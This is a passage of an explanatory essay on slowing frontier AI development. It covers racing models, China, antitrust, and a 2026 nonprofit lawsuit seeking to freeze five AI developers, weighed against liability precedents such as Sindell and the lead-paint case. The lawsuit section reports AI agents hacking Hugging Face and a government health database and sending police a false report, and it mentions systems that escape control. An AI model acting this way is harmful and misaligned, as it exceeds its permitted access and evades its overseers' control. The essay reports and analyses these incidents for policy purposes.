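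If the prize is smaller, the rivals may speed up when one company slows slightly. The model also leaves out customers, engineers and investors who might move to the rivals, and most replacement would probably happen through such moves.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord. Because the accord doesn't limit research, the companies still have as much to gain from speed. If they all put a quarter of their compute into safety research instead of a twentieth, they would race even faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. The best common rule would nearly end capabilities research at first and stretch the race to 69 months, which is much more drastic than anything Larsen and Dean propose. With a delay of at most a year, which is closer to Larsen and Dean's estimate, the risk would still be 47%.

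### China

Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies might not. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei insists on keeping the American lead, partly by restricting the chips China can buy.

Gan examines this objection in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), where the follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this help fades as the follower gets closer, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. If Chinese companies depend this much on American research, they would replace only part of the progress that American companies gave up. However, Gan derived the 81% from assumptions about the two countries and didn't measure it.

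Slowing down alone could still backfire. Gan finds that some domestic rules, such as a monthly limit on risk, reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one worldwide. These rules delay the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

An agreement avoids this if each country has time to respond when the other cheats. That time shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding compute. At the start, a follower that cheated would need twelve months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than it is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start.

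The pause in Plan A would last five years, so it would need much better monitoring or some other way to slow cheating. One option would be to limit the growth of compute as well as research, because in the model cheating gets faster as compute grows.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to develop their products more slowly may look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Gan notes that even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards.

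The law allows some cooperation between companies. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting rather than banning them outright. A limit on risky research is easier to defend than an agreement on prices, but such a limit could still protect the companies from competition.

A legal limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same regulation haven't conspired. A court order would have a similar effect if the lawsuit nonprofits filed in November succeeded. American law also generally lets competitors lobby for legislation together. Antitrust law may therefore excuse a company from making a private deal, but not from asking for a law or publishing its own figures.

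### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company now in the lead shouldn't decide how fast the race goes, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing.

The objection is a strong reason to let governments set the limits, but it doesn't show that pacing is a bad idea, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else. The design of the limits matters too. If each company could use at most 15% of its chips for capabilities research, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 and a newcomer with 10,000 could use 1,500. The leader would keep its hundredfold advantage, and the newcomer could no longer narrow it by devoting most of its chips to research.

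A limit on the number of chips would be better for newcomers. If no company could use more than 100,000 chips for capabilities research, the newcomer could use all of its own, and the leader could use only ten times as many.

### The benefits people would wait for

Slowing AI may also delay cures. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

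About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, and a slowdown delays this by one year. The delay then costs six million lives. If the danger is that AI kills all eight billion people, the slowdown saves more lives than it costs, on average, when it lowers that danger by more than:

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075%

If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be 0.375%. People who accept this method of counting should therefore support a year's delay even if it reduces the risk only slightly. The method counts only people alive today, and someone who gives more weight to benefits that are certain than to small chances of disaster might disagree.

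Customers would also lose something, though perhaps not much. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that starts by putting all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in a year, so it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. In one version, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. However, they would lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, which many would be unlikely to accept.

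These results depend on how much safety researchers can learn in the extra time, which nobody has measured. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models of the time, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is wrong about today's models, slowing down could even increase the danger. When Gan assumes in the racing model that safety researchers learn nothing, a delay only means living with dangerous models for longer, and the companies wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

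## One lawsuit against five AI developers

A court could restrain competing companies at once, without waiting for them to agree or for Congress to pass a law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits are the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the child-safety campaigners Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no company had filed a response by the next day. By early December there were no reports of a ruling.

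The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful or unfair business practice, not just those that are unfair to competitors. They can't win damages under it, but a judge can order a company to stop a practice or block one it only "proposes to engage" in, which makes the law useful for a case about the future.

According to Bot Mutiny, the groups call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or surpasses people in general, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or a highway. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of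 Advanced AI*, their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, says the companies do this by knowingly building systems that pose catastrophic risk.

### The harm so far and the harm they fear

Some of the alleged harm has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Other agents tried to hack a university library, broke into an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. These incidents are serious, but far less so than the deaths of everyone on Earth, which the groups also want to prevent.

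The groups rely largely on statements by the companies' own leaders to show that danger. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk has said that AI could destroy civilisation. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Even *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Today Headline article about an earlier lawsuit in Hawaii, accepts that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's figure is more useful to the groups, but it covers AI as a whole rather than Anthropic's next model.

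Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they themselves have lost money or property. Boston 25 News reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in a case brought by a doctors' association. The groups may therefore be able to sue before a catastrophe happens, although the staff time they have lost has little to do with the size of the danger.

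### A ceiling for each company

Athrappully (2026) reports that the groups want an immediate ban on developing or releasing any system more capable than its developer's best current model. The order they seek would also stop work on AI built to improve itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

The order would limit what the models can do, but not how much compute the companies use. All five could keep buying chips and run ten times as many copies of today's models, so the order would do little about harms that grow with the amount of AI at work. It would also set a different limit for each company. The leading company could keep its best model, while the company in fifth place couldn't build an equally good one, even though a second such model would probably add less danger than the first.

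Someone would also have to decide what "more capable" means. If a company's best model scores 80 on a programming test and 60 on a biology test, is a new model with scores of 75 and 70 more capable? A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but as methods improved, developers could train more capable models without exceeding it.

### A catastrophe without a known culprit

Someone who sues for damages normally has to show a probability of more than 50% that the defendant caused their injury. Nobody can show this before an AI catastrophe happens, because nobody has been injured yet. Even afterwards, the victims might not know whose model caused the harm, for instance if investigators couldn't trace an attack by AI agents to its source. If the five companies were equally likely to be responsible, the probability for each would be 20%, which is too low to meet the standard.

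California law helps the plaintiff a little. Athrappully reports that a developer there can't defend itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue, however, that Anthropic's model caused the harm.

### Market shares of a drug

The California Supreme Court dealt with an unknown culprit in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Judith Sindell had a malignant bladder tumour, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

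The court already had a rule for two careless hunters who fire towards the same man at the same moment, when only one of them hits him. Both are liable unless one can prove that the shot wasn't his. But both hunters were in court, whereas perhaps none of the five drug companies left in Sindell's case had made her mother's pills. By four votes to three, the judges therefore created a new rule, market-share liability. To use it, Sindell had to show that:

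- DES had injured her, and the companies were at fault for selling it;
- they had all made it from the same formula;
- it wasn't her fault that she couldn't identify the maker;
- the companies she sued had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken.

Each company then owed a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already avoided liability because it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

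The rule is reasonably fair because a company's total payments roughly match the damage it did. If DES injured 1,000 women and each suffered $1 million of damage, a company with a fifth of the market probably injured about 200 of them, causing about $200 million of damage. Under the rule it pays each of the 1,000 women $200,000, which is also $200 million. It pays many women it never harmed, but it underpays the women it did harm by about the same total.

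Errors from dividing liability by market share wouldn't cancel out for AI, because a catastrophe might happen only once, with one company's model as the cause. The other four would then pay for a harm they had no part in. Market share is also a poor guide to risk when the products differ, because a company with few customers could build the most dangerous model. Sindell was already ill when she sued, so her case could help the victims of an AI disaster divide the damages among the companies, but it gives a judge no reason to stop a company beforehand.

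### Lead paint on the walls

People v. ConAgra (2017) is more useful to the groups because it was about preventing injuries as well as explaining past ones. Ten California cities and counties sued paint companies because lead paint in old houses was poisoning children. In most houses, nobody could tell which company had made the paint.

The appeal court didn't require the cities and counties to find out. They had to show that lead paint in homes was a public nuisance, and that each company had helped create it by promoting the paint for indoor use despite knowing the danger. Making or selling lead paint wasn't enough. The promotion didn't have to be the main cause, but its contribution had to be more than negligible or theoretical.

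At trial, the judge had ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. The appeal court upheld this only for houses built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use after that. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. The money was for making houses safe, whether or not a child living there had already fallen ill.

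The groups can argue that AI companies, like the lead paint companies, are promoting something they know to be dangerous. For evidence, they can quote Amodei, while the cities had to search through decades-old advertisements. But the lead paint was already on the walls and doctors knew how it harmed children, whereas a future AI model doesn't exist yet and experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

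Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend nuisance law. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar lead-paint claim in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. That objection is weaker against an AI company that runs its models on its own servers and can switch them off.

### When an order needs no culprit

If five fireworks warehouses stand on one street, each with a 1% chance of exploding in any year, a judge can order them all to move without predicting which one will explode, because each owner is already putting the neighbours at risk. Not knowing who caused a harm is therefore mainly a problem for people who want damages. The four groups want a court order, so they have to prove how dangerous each company's work is.

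That may be just as hard. American judges can forbid a threatened nuisance, but they generally want the harm to be highly probable and not merely possible. Whether it counts as probable depends on whether they consider the warehouses one at a time. Over twenty years, the chance that a particular warehouse explodes is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The chance that at least one of the five does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

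Each owner can truthfully say that his warehouse will probably never explode, even though one of the five probably will. If the judge considers each warehouse's risk only separately, a street with many small risks gets less protection than a street with one large risk.

California's courts have added up different parties' contributions to a harm before, at least when the harm had already begun. In 1884, the state's Supreme Court stopped the Gold Run company from dumping mining debris into a river, even though other mines were dumping there too. But anyone could see the debris, and its effects built up gradually. The 1% in the warehouse example is an assumption, and nobody can measure the corresponding figure for an AI company.

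### Making companies pay for one another

Even if victims can prove which company caused a catastrophe, that company may not have enough money to pay for it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the other leading AI companies should jointly pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from measures such as its compute, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already do something similar through state funds that pay a bankrupt insurer's customers.

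Suppose a company, Cedar, has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage but could pay only $400 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but Cedar's expected cost is only 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. The other $6 billion falls on its victims, so Cedar has too little reason to be careful. Under Friedman's proposal, its four rivals would have to cover that $6 billion.

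Suppose Cedar could halve its risk by spending $4 billion a year on safety. It would save only $2 billion, so it wouldn't do this by itself, but its rivals would save $3 billion between them. All five would be better off if the rivals paid part of the bill, or if they pressed Cedar to accept inspections. Today they would have no financial reason to care, unless a disaster at Cedar also damaged their own businesses.

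Each rival might still leave the inspecting to the other three. The herders faced the same problem, but four companies with large sums at stake should find it easier to organise than a village does. Friedman suggests that they could share safety tools, agree on audits or set up a joint insurer that charges riskier members more. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but that Congress or a state could add an explicit exemption to be sure. The exemption seems wise, since customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in September for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

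Friedman also considers whether companies would take more risks if they knew that rivals would help pay. He answers mainly that the rivals should pay nothing until the company at fault has spent everything it has. That would normally destroy the company, which might be unfortunate if it was about to make an important safety discovery. Lawmakers could instead keep it in business and treat the rivals' payments as loans.

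The proposal has two larger gaps. First, as Friedman accepts, it works only if courts have already found some company liable, so it doesn't help when nobody knows whose model did the damage. A legislature could combine it with the rule from Sindell's case and make all five companies pay according to their riskiness, which would at least be a better measure than market share. Second, money can't compensate for the worst outcomes. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which the five companies together might be unable to pay. Liability can make companies more careful about disasters they expect to survive, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so for that risk the groups have a better case for an order in advance.

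### What the companies could answer

The companies could first argue that the five of them together haven't injured anyone. If one company's agent breaks into a database, the owner can sue that company. The groups attribute only a risk to all five, and the companies could argue that a fear many experts share is not proof. This argument is stronger against a complete freeze than against an order to keep dangerous agents off the internet during tests, because the recorded incidents directly support the narrower order.

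The companies also behave differently. The incidents at the start of the complaint all involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has raised concerns about safety, but he also wrote in August that AI will bring people more prosperity, health and freedom, so it is harder to show that he knowingly created a danger. In the lead-paint trial, the judge cleared two of the five companies because the evidence against them was too weak. A judge in this case might also clear Google, Meta or SpaceX. But if only OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop, the other three could take their customers and engineers, and the order would achieve much less.

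OpenAI made a version of this argument after Florida asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. The company said that rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company" (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). The November lawsuit partly meets this objection by naming five companies, but it leaves out every developer in China and many elsewhere. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, the Irreplaceable Education Fund thinks a pause needn't weaken the United States if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing. But a judge in San Francisco can't negotiate an agreement with Beijing, and the freeze might begin years before anyone negotiates one.

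Finally, the companies could say that judges shouldn't make technology policy. OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in 2011, in a case where several states had asked a federal judge to cap five power companies' emissions. The Court held that Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has scientists and can consult the public. No federal agency has a comparable job for AI. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the chief federal judge in Northern California has asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" will leave the matter to the courts.

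But California's legislature has already passed a law on the largest models, and the companies can argue that lawmakers considered the danger and chose disclosure over a ban. The groups can reply that a law doesn't necessarily permit everything it doesn't forbid. California's courts have accepted that distinction in other unfair-competition cases.

The freeze would be harder for a judge to manage than the lead-paint fund, because inspectors can tell when a house is free of lead. UA.News reports that the groups want work suspended until the companies prove that people can control the technology. The judge would have to decide what counts as proof, and decide again for every new model.
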